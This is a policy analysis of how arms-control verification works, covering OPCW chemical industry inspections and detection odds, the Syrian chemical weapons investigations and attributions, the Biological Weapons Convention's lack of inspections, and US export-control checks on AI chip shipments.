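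Most declarations arrive on time. Of the 88 states that declared facilities or activities for 2023, 68 met the deadline (OPCW, 2025). The torture convention has a worse record, with about 44 per cent of parties having a report overdue. However, the chemical figure leaves out any state that had something to declare and sent nothing.

### One inspection from selection to report

The OPCW uses software to choose which factories using Schedule 2 chemicals to inspect, based on the risk suggested by each site's declaration and the time since any earlier visit. In the experience of the UK National Authority (UKNA), inspectors return to Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average, and to Schedule 1 sites every two to three.

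The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before its team reaches a Schedule 2 site. For Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities, the minimum is 120 hours. Five days is probably too short to dismantle a production line without leaving traces, but it is long enough to move some drums of chemicals. In 2024, states discussed lengthening the notice period.

Two to four inspectors usually come. British officials meet them at the airport, check their UN passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. At the factory, a manager briefs them for up to three hours, because the declaration does not describe how the site makes its products. The inspectors then agree a plan for the visit with the company and the officials. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or other production facility.

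Inspectors are instructed to check that the declaration is consistent, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to weapons. They look at production areas, control rooms, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings. The UKNA tells companies to expect questions about gas detectors, air filters and the medicines in the first-aid room. Workers making a nerve agent would need unusual protection, and a filter system may be harder to explain away than a falsely labelled drum.

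Inspectors then check the records to try to account for all the material that entered and left the site, a calculation called a mass balance. If the factory began the year with 20 tonnes of a chemical, bought 100, used 90 in its products, sold 5 and lost 3 as waste, it should have 22 tonnes left. If only 12 tonnes are in storage, the company has to explain where the other 10 went. Inspectors compare invoices, delivery notes and stock records, which are harder to falsify consistently than one annual total.

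Mullen's *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1990 study for Los Alamos National Laboratory, examined what chemical inspectors could learn from nuclear ones. Mullen warned, before the treaty existed, that materials accounting would have limitations for chemicals. At a plant that handles 10,000 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 100 tonnes could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. Mullen suggested more short-notice random inspections as one way around the problem.

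Inspectors can also ask for samples. The factory's staff take them while the inspectors and officials watch, and the inspectors normally analyse them on site or nearby. If this is impossible, the samples can go to laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. A state cannot refuse sampling, but only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included it, compared with 11 of 241 in 2015. Nearly all inspections therefore rely on what inspectors see and read.

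### Managed access and confidentiality

Managed access lets a company protect secrets that have nothing to do with weapons, such as a cheaper way of making a drug. The company can remove unrelated papers from offices, hide equipment and screens, or limit how many inspectors enter a room. It can also use random selective access. For example, it might keep most of its filing cabinets shut but let inspectors choose one to open, so it cannot know in advance which one to remove evidence from.

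Even with these protections, the company must still show that it is complying. If inspectors see too little to rule out the production of Schedule 1 chemicals, they can record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member that the state may be in breach. The company therefore has a reason to offer other evidence in place of what it hides. The UKNA advises firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion.

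The inspectors' notes also need protection. Before inspectors leave, British officials check that they have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the site's consent. The company agrees how confidential the report should be, and OPCW staff can read sensitive information only if they need it for their work. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime in Britain. The OPCW keeps the details of a factory visit confidential, which it can do because it has other ways to make a company cooperate. Human rights committees publish their findings because publicity is their main means of pressure.

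The team produces a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the company and officials can comment on it. A final report usually follows within two weeks. Small errors, such as an outdated address, lead to a request for further information. More serious ones, such as a plant missing from the declaration, become an "issue requiring further attention", and the most serious finding is an "uncertainty".

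Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. They found 11 issues requiring further attention and recommended further information in 108 cases. Mistakes in declarations also led them to visit three plants that did not qualify for inspection. The visits catch clerical errors and may also have deterred cheating, but a year without any detected violation is weak evidence that inspectors would catch a government determined to deceive them.

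### Inspectors, money and the number of visits

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Most of them, 130, were at other chemical production facilities. Inspectors also visited 49 Schedule 2 sites, 11 Schedule 1 sites and 10 Schedule 3 sites. The number of inspections was 241 every year from 2015 to 2019. It fell to 82 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel, and has not returned to its earlier level. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the members' annual conference, urged the organisation to keep to the higher number. In March 2026, however, the Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent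 even the 210 inspections approved for that year.

The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). Thirty-two states were behind with their contributions. Industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, or about 11 per inspection. The OPCW has at least 53 inspectors, since that many attended training courses between October 2025 and March 2026.

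Nuclear inspectors could be much more thorough than chemical inspectors. In 1990, Mullen reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had about 200 inspectors, who spent roughly 10,000 days a year on site at about 900 facilities and other locations, or about 11 days per location. The OPCW's industry inspections in 2024 averaged less than half a day for each site it could have visited. The OPCW has to check a sample of sites because closely monitoring every plant would require a far larger organisation.

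### What a random sample can find

Suppose that k of N sites are cheating and the OPCW picks n of them at random. The number of possible selections is C(N, n), which means the number of ways to choose n things from N. The selections that miss every cheat number C(N − k, n), because all n sites must come from the honest ones. The chance of visiting at least one cheat is therefore

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

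In 2024, N was 5,072 and n was 200. For a single cheating site, the formula simplifies to n/N, or 3.9 per cent. If the OPCW makes a fresh selection every year, the chance of inspecting that site at least once in ten years is 33 per cent. It would be 39 per cent if inspectors never visited the same site twice.

A larger programme is easier to find. With cheating at five sites, inspectors have an 18 per cent chance of visiting at least one within a year and an 87 per cent chance within ten years. With cheating at ten sites, the chances are 33 and 98 per cent. Chemical inspections therefore have a reasonable chance of eventually reaching a programme spread across several declared factories, but a poor chance of quickly reaching one hidden in a single factory. To have a 50 per cent chance of visiting that single factory within a year, inspectors would need to carry out 2,536 inspections, almost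 13 times the present number.

In practice, the OPCW is more likely to inspect sites that handle the chemicals most useful for weapons. The table applies the formula to each category separately, assuming one cheating site and a new random selection every year.

| Category | Inspectable sites, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
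| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 87% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 24% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 27% |
| All sites at equal odds | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 33% |

If every site had been equally likely to be inspected, Schedule 2 sites would have received about nine inspections. The OPCW carried out 42 there, which raised each site's yearly chance of inspection from 3.9 to 18 per cent. The chance for other production facilities fell only from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent, because there are so many of them.

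Weighting helps only if cheating happens where the weights are high. A government that understood the system would choose one of the 4,441 other facilities and face about a one-in-four chance of an inspection in ten years. When selecting Schedule 3 sites and other facilities, the OPCW also lowers the odds for mixed sites it has already inspected. This spreads inspections more widely, but it means the operators of a recently inspected mixed site can expect not to be inspected again for a while.

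Inspectors may also miss cheating during a visit. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of detecting it at a single site over ten years falls from 33 to 18 per cent, assuming every site is equally likely to be inspected. Even so, such odds may deter a government with a lot to lose, as UNIDIR and VERTIC argued about low levels of verification in general.

An undeclared site has no chance of being selected for a routine inspection, even if the OPCW inspects all 5,072 eligible sites. The same is true of the 430 declared facilities below the inspection thresholds. Someone else, perhaps a defector or an intelligence service, has to identify an undeclared site. A state could then demand a challenge inspection, though none has ever done so. An undeclared data centre would escape random checks on declared ones for the same reason.

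### Import and export records that do not match

Trade records could also help find a secret factory, because it needs raw materials. If one state declares exporting 50 tonnes of a chemical and the buyer's government declares no import, somebody should ask where the shipment went.

Exporting and importing states' records are too inconsistent for comparing them to work well. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of those 807 transfers (70 per cent), involving 89 states. A discrepancy that concealed a diversion to weapons would be hard to pick out among hundreds of innocent ones.

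Some of the mismatches probably come from different counting rules. Britain applies no minimum quantity to Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in its national totals, according to the UK government, so its figures will exceed those of a partner that ignores small shipments. The exporting and importing countries can also record a shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January. Officials from 16 countries met in Madrid in October 2024 to compare ways of resolving the discrepancies, according to the OPCW (2025).

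Records of Schedule 1 transfers are much better. States declared 29 transfers for 2023. The sending and receiving governments had both notified and declared 28 of these, and the other appeared only in the recipient's records. These shipments are few, and governments notify the OPCW about each one instead of just adding it to an annual total. Doing the same for Schedule 3 chemicals would be far more work, because 124 states traded about 569,000 tonnes of them.

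### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of the weapons that states declared. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, along with 417,833 unfilled munitions and other devices. On 7 July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the United States, the last of the eight, had finished destroying its stockpile. States also declared 97 former weapons factories, of which they demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses. Inspectors still return to some of the converted plants.

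Weapons stockpiles were easier to verify than the chemical industry. Each owner had declared at the outset how much it held, and inspectors could watch the weapons being destroyed at a small number of plants. They did not have to judge what a chemical was for, because every tonne had to be destroyed. The system also allowed secrecy that did not affect the result. One of the eight states with declared stockpiles, widely identified as South Korea, asked the OPCW not to name it, and official reports still call it "a State Party".

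The United States finished the work 11 years after the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. The total covers only declared weapons, so it excludes whatever Syria concealed.

Some of the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War are still there. By 31 January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, and OPCW inspectors had verified their destruction. China's declared total was 153,677 at the end of 2024, and it rises as excavation teams dig up more, so the 86 per cent of declared items destroyed does not show how much of the whole job is done. Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027, according to the Chinese delegation, as reported in *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

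### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectorate and no compulsory declarations. Since 1987, its members have asked one another to report yearly on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. These reports are voluntary in practice, and no international body checks them.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other members could consult Moscow or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, but they had no right to send inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that defectors, rather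 than the treaty's own procedures, exposed the programme. One defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had directed one of the programme's institutes before he fled to Britain in 1989.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Routine inspections might have helped, because many of the Soviet sites posed as civilian institutes or drug factories. Under rules like those for the chemical industry, the Soviet Union would have had to either declare these sites and risk an inspection, or omit them and risk someone noticing. But one disguised factory among thousands would still have had a low chance of being inspected in any given year, and inspectors might have seen only what looked like a vaccine plant.

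Members have since tried to add verification. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed system because of concerns about proprietary information. In CBW Magazine (2025), an Indian journal on chemical and biological weapons, Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that an effective treaty would need declarations, visits and inspections similar to the OPCW's, although they think such a change is unlikely soon. Tonnage thresholds would be of little use in such a treaty, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample within days. Whether a site must make a declaration would have to depend on the organisms it handles and the equipment it has.

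## How chemical weapons allegations are investigated

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand short-notice challenge inspections of places that routine inspectors never visit. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute, called this right a key element of the treaty's verification system, but no state has ever used it. When Syrian forces attacked towns with sarin and chlorine, governments instead relied on investigations they devised during the war. The investigators eventually named the attackers, but inspectors found hidden weapons only after the Syrian government fell.

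### How a challenge inspection works

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its request for an inspection to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information that made it suspicious. The Director-General checks that the request meets the requirements and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

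The Council also has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Most international bodies need a majority before they can act, but here the inspection goes ahead unless that many members object, so a few powerful allies could not block it.

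The treaty's Verification Annex sets the timetable. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside within 108. With the 12 hours' notice before arrival, the host gets up to five days' warning, the same as a Schedule 3 plant gets before a routine visit. Unlike in a routine visit, inspectors can watch the exits for much of that time, so the host may be able to scrub a laboratory but will struggle to drive the equipment away. The visit lasts up to 84 hours.

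The host can use managed access, as a factory can during a routine visit. The inspectors report what they found and how much access and cooperation they received. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

### Why no state has demanded one

One explanation is fear of retaliation. Many governments keep small amounts of nerve agent for testing gas masks and antidotes, and they would not want a hostile state choosing which of their defence laboratories inspectors enter. Governments seldom admit to this motive, so the evidence for it is circumstantial. In 2018, Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that British officials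 alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally raised it at the OPCW. Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW only to confirm key findings, especially which chemical the attackers had used. Britain may have feared that Russia would demand an inspection in return, or it may have doubted that inspectors could find anything in such a large country.

A government may hesitate to request an inspection for fear of raising a false alarm. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that a warehouse holds banned weapons, and that five days' warning gives the host an even chance of clearing them out. There is then a 60 per cent chance that inspectors will find nothing, made up of a 20 per cent chance that the warehouse never held weapons and a 40 per cent chance that the host removed them. If they find nothing, the accuser should still put the probability of guilt at two in three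 (0.4 ÷ 0.6), but most other governments will see only a failed accusation. The accuser will also have disclosed some of its intelligence, and perhaps exposed the person or satellite that supplied it.

The treaty offers quieter ways to raise a suspicion. One member can ask another for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. It can also ask through the Executive Council, which may have experts examine the available information. If 60 days pass without a satisfactory answer, the member can call for a special session of all the members. Two states can also agree to a private inspection. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years, reports that these cooperative methods worked reasonably well before Syria joined, though sometimes slowly. The Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus for its first 15 years, and one observer described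 a "culture of deferral".

The Syrian case helps to distinguish between these explanations. In September 2013, the Council told inspectors to visit any site that a member identified as part of Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought a visit unwarranted or the states concerned had settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such a visit. According to Trapp, no state used this stronger right either, so the risk of losing a Council vote does not explain their restraint. Fear of retaliation also seems a weak explanation, because the United States bombed Syria in 2017 and 2018. Trapp suggests that governments thought the political risks were too high and worried that a botched first attempt would damage the procedure. By 2014 they also had two alternatives that Syria had accepted, and its consent mattered because the accused government controlled much of the inspectors'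 security during the war.

Some critics think this caution was a mistake. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have demanded an inspection after the attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. It also questions the decision to target a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had reported no prohibited activity after a visit in late 2017. A challenge inspection would at least have tested the coalition's information before the airstrikes destroyed the centre, although finding an empty laboratory would have raised the same problem as the warehouse example.

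### Syria's declaration and its gaps

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. A United Nations team with OPCW staff confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to identify the attackers. After Western governments threatened military strikes, Syria agreed to join the treaty and give up its stockpile, under pressure from Russia and the United States (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026).

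Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to the Associated Press (2026), chemical weapons at 26 locations. A joint mission of the UN and the OPCW eliminated this declared stockpile in about a year, during a civil war. Inspectors used tamper-proof cameras with satellite positioning to check places without going there. The disarmament operation succeeded, but watching the destruction of declared chemicals could not show whether Syria had declared everything.

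In 2014, the Director-General set up the Declaration Assessment Team to look for gaps in Syria's declaration. Its members interviewed Syrian officials, took samples and compared the answers with the paperwork. For example, a swab from a building might show traces of a nerve agent that Syria had never declared there, or a factory might have used more of an ingredient than its stated output required. The team recorded each discrepancy as an issue and asked Syria to explain it.

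By October 2024, the team had documented 26 issues and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which spent years documenting abuses by Bashar al-Assad's government. The amendments acknowledged parts of the programme that Syria had left out. An honest government might correct its declaration a few times, but Syria amended its declaration every six or seven months, on average, for 11 years. The OPCW formally assessed that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete, and it could not say where the missing weapons were.

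### From confirming attacks to naming attackers

The Director-General set up a second body, the Fact-Finding Mission, in 2014 after new reports of attacks with toxic chemicals. Many of the reports concerned chlorine, which isn't on the treaty's schedules because water companies and factories use it so widely. The treaty still covers chlorine through the general purpose criterion, the rule that any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. The mission was to establish whether someone had used a chemical as a weapon, but it had no authority to say who.

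The International Peace Institute (2017) reported that the OPCW could deploy an investigation in under 24 hours. But in Syria, security problems kept inspectors from reaching the site of the Douma attack until two weeks after it happened, and chlorine gas disperses within hours.

Both new bodies depended on Syria's consent. Trapp regards them as evidence that the OPCW could adapt, but with drawbacks. The missions had no negotiated terms of reference, unlike the treaty's own inspections, whose rules governments had spent years negotiating. They could do only what Syria and later Russia would support. The standard of proof was also unspecified, which made it easier for both governments to attack the findings.

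In 2015, the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. Russia, Syria's ally, supported the resolution. On 26 October 2017, the joint investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed proposals to extend their mandate, and the investigation ended in November. In the OPCW's Executive Council, Iran and Russia proposed a decision questioning the investigators' results and integrity, while Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States proposed one holding Syria responsible. The Council agreed on neither.

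The Salisbury poisoning gave Britain another reason to want investigators who could name attackers, and Britain took the proposal to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018, a special session of all OPCW members told the organisation's staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Eighty-two states voted in favour and 24 against, while another 46 attended but took neither side. The 82 votes were 77 per cent of those cast, above the two-thirds the treaty requires when members cannot reach consensus.

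Opponents said that the decision effectively amended the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's authority. Its supporters could point to the existing rules on alleged use, under which inspectors are already supposed to report anything that might show where a weapon came from. The new powers are also much more limited than a court's. The Investigation and Identification Team gathers facts and names those it holds responsible, and member governments decide what to do. The team can pass its evidence to a separate UN body that helps national prosecutors, so its work can still lead to a criminal trial. Opponents lost two more votes later in 2018. China and Russia's proposed decision on the OPCW's integrity failed by 82 votes to 30, and the budget that paid for the new team passed by 99 to 27.

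| Attack | Chemical | Who investigators held responsible | Year they said so | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | 2017 | Under 7 months |
| Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force | 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 2021 | 3 years |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 2023 | Almost 5 years |
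| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | 2024 | Over 8 years |
| Kafr Zita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 2026 | Over 9 years |

The joint investigators reached the first of these conclusions, and the Investigation and Identification Team reached the rest. The veto ended the joint investigative body and caused a long delay, because a new team had to recruit staff, settle its methods and collect evidence from towns that had since changed hands. Assad had lost power by the time the new team named those responsible at Kafr Zita.

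In July 2020, after the Ltamenah findings, the Executive Council gave Syria a list of steps to take, including declaring the weapons it had used there. Syria did not complete them, and on 21 April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Syria could no longer vote in the annual conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold any office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

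Syria kept all its duties after the suspension, which did little to change the government's behaviour. Losing its vote at the OPCW was a minor penalty for a state that had already endured sanctions and airstrikes. The OPCW can recommend tougher collective measures, but only the Security Council can authorise force, and Russia has a veto there.

### How investigators link a sample to an attacker

Investigators must first show that a sample came from where they say it did. They seal the container, number it and record everyone who handles it, which creates a chain of custody from the site to the laboratory. If the chain is broken, the accused can suggest that somebody tampered with the sample, even if the result is correct.

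The OPCW then sends samples to designated laboratories in member states, which must be accredited for the type of analysis and regularly pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. One network handles environmental samples such as soil and metal, and another handles biological samples such as blood. Before shipping the samples, the OPCW's own laboratory gives them new codes and adds control samples with known contents, so the analysts can't tell which vials came from Syria. If a laboratory reports sarin in a clean control, the OPCW knows not to rely on its other results.

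Finding sarin shows that it was used but not who used it, because several governments and at least one terrorist group have made it. To narrow the list, chemists look for markers, which are additives or impurities left by a particular production method. Syria's method used a compound called hexamine, and investigators found hexamine in samples from several of the attacks. Hexamine alone is limited evidence, because it is also used in camping stove fuel and some military explosives, either of which could have left it at a bomb site.

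Several markers together are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a marker occurs in 90 per cent of sarin made by the Syrian method and 10 per cent of sarin from elsewhere. If investigators start with even odds that a sample is Syrian, finding the marker raises the probability to 90 per cent. A second marker with the same rates raises it to almost 99 per cent, provided the two are independent. The joint investigators had such additional evidence for Khan Shaykhun because the OPCW had kept analyses of ingredients from the stockpile Syria declared in 2013. Impurities in the sarin from the town matched those analyses.

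A chemical match identifies the stockpile but not who used it, since rebels might in theory have captured some. Investigators therefore also study how the weapon was delivered. At Khan Shaykhun, they had a crater, fragments including the filling caps of a chemical bomb, and evidence that Syrian warplanes were nearby at the time. Only the government's side had aircraft capable of dropping such bombs there. Satellite images and videos can establish when a crater appeared, and interviews with survivors and doctors can establish symptoms and timing. Witnesses may be mistaken or partisan, so their accounts are most convincing when they match physical evidence that the witnesses could not have known about.

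### Russian and Syrian objections

Syria and Russia repeatedly denied at the time that government forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Their strongest complaint about Khan Shaykhun concerned the chain of custody. The Fact-Finding Mission judged a visit to the town too dangerous, so it relied on environmental samples that others had collected. However, inspectors had helped collect some medical samples from victims in Turkey, and these also showed exposure to sarin. The Syrian government then supplied its own samples from the crater area, which an opposition group could hardly have tampered with, and these also contained sarin and hexamine.

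The dispute about Douma was harder to settle. Inspectors found two gas cylinders, one on a roof and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling, and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used chlorine as a weapon. Trapp lists the objections Syria and Russia raised in 2019. They questioned how the mission had chosen its laboratories and witnesses, said nothing substantiated the reported number of victims, and denied that the evidence showed an aircraft had dropped the cylinders. They also complained that some findings were probabilistic, but nearly all forensic findings are, and rejecting them for that reason would exclude most evidence.

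One of the OPCW's own inspectors supported the objection about the aircraft, arguing in a leaked assessment that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand. The OPCW replied that assigning responsibility had not been part of the Fact-Finding Mission's job, and a later internal inquiry found that the inspector had lacked access to much of the evidence. In 2023, the Investigation and Identification Team considered and rejected the theory that opponents of the government had staged the scene. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The team's account is more thorough than the leaked assessment, but the OPCW would have been in a better position if it had addressed the disagreement openly in its original report.

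Critics also accused the investigators of political bias. The special missions in Syria relied mostly on trust funds made up of voluntary contributions from interested governments. This is a poor arrangement for a body that needs both sides to accept its impartiality, though it does not show that money influenced any finding. Trapp recommends moving some of the cost to the regular budget. The critics' objections to procedure are more convincing than their objections to the findings about who carried out the attacks. Neither Syria nor Russia had an account of the sarin attacks that explained the chemical match, the bomb fragments and the aircraft together.

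### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to help the OPCW find whatever was left of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Israel had meanwhile bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep their contents away from extremists, and the strikes may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. In 2025 the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

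By June 2026, Syria had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its ambassador told the Security Council (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). The work had paused in the spring. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the OPCW evacuated its team on 17 March because of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran.

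The team returned, and in May inspectors and Syrian officials recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs from several undeclared sites, along with ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, according to Abdulghany. Syria detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, including major generals, and then amended the declaration again. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency, lists the additions as a production facility, two storage facilities, empty chemical munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents.

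These finds allow an unusually direct check on the inspectors' earlier judgements.

| Question | What investigators had concluded | What the finds of 2026 add |
|---|---|---|
| Was Syria's declaration complete? | They could not confirm it in any year from 2014 | An undeclared factory, two stores and a nerve-agent ingredient |
| Did Syria keep bombs for sarin? | Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun | Aerial bombs of the same type at undeclared sites |
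| Where did the Ghouta rockets come from? | The UN team had confirmed the sarin but could not name the attackers | Rockets of the same type among the government's hidden weapons |
| Was hexamine part of the Syrian recipe? | They had treated it as a marker | Hexamine found with the other sarin materials |
| Did a helicopter drop the Douma cylinders? | Yes, according to the 2023 report | No reported find that bears on this |

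The inspectors were right to be suspicious and interpreted the sarin evidence correctly, but they had much less success in finding the weapons. They could question officials and take samples, and they recognised within about a year that the declaration was false. They needed another twelve years and a change of government to get into the right buildings. A challenge inspection might have shortened this delay, but only if some state had known which building to name.

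Syria may have concealed only a modest amount by weight. The 2013 agreement led to the removal of roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and nothing reported so far is on that scale. But a sarin attack needs only a small fraction of such a stockpile, so verified removal of 99 per cent can still leave enough to kill hundreds of people. Syria's forces carried out several sarin attacks after its declared weapons had been destroyed under international observation.

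Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame for the new finds without an adequate investigation, and that others should examine the evidence in a depoliticised way. The new Syrian government has a motive to blame its predecessor. Abdulghany observes that the new government's cooperation helps to ease sanctions and attract money for reconstruction. But it would have been difficult to fabricate dozens of specialised munitions, the right ingredients and thousands of pages of matching documents. OPCW inspectors also checked the inventories themselves.

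On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. It adopted a proposal sponsored by 67 states by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", the German broadcaster DW reported. The 2021 decision had instead made restoration conditional on the Director-General reporting that Syria had completed all the measures demanded in 2020, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Changing the condition made political sense because the government that had refused to complete the measures no longer existed. On the same day, the Council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared materials at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus.

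In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. These were at most 60 per cent of the munitions found in May. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that another OPCW team identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons in early November. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the organisation, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be completely accurate. Israeli airstrikes and the regional war had made the remnants harder to trace, even though the government wanted inspectors to find them.

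## How export controls gather evidence, and what chip smuggling shows

A government that builds weapons in secret usually has to buy something abroad. In the 1980s, Iraq made mustard gas and nerve agents partly with chemicals and equipment from Western companies, and exporting countries founded the Australia Group in response. Export controls turn such purchases into evidence by requiring sellers to file paperwork with their own governments before the goods leave. Those governments can collect this evidence without first sending inspectors into the suspect's country. US controls on AI chips now directly test how well such paperwork shows where sensitive technology ends up.

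### One shipment from classification to end-use check

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell 64 servers, each containing eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a cloud provider in Malaysia. It first checks the chips against the US control list, which covers goods and technologies that need a licence before export. The list scores AI chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores nearly 16,000, above the main threshold of 4,800.

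The company then applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application names the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, and describes what the end user will do with the servers. Officials check the names against blacklists and intelligence. They can also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer promises, for example, not to resell the servers without permission.

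If the bureau grants the licence, the exporter declares the shipment's contents, value and destination, and customs officers can open the boxes. After delivery, US officials may carry out an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as the buyer said. Here they would go to the Malaysian data centre, count the servers and compare serial numbers with the invoice. Unlike OPCW inspectors, they have no treaty right to enter, so they need the consent of the company and usually of its government. If the bureau could not check a buyer, it can restrict later sales to that buyer.

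All the evidence gathered before the visit comes from people who profit from the sale. In mid-2025 the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to check it, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers deal with every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Even a careful count during a visit shows only where the servers were that day. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said the bureau has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after their first export.

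### What governments tell one another

A buyer turned down in Japan can try a supplier in Germany, so members of the four export-control regimes notify one another of the licences they refuse. Under the no-undercut rule in the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a government is expected to consult the one that refused a licence before approving essentially the same sale. The rule protects security and also companies in the stricter country, which would otherwise lose the business to a competitor.

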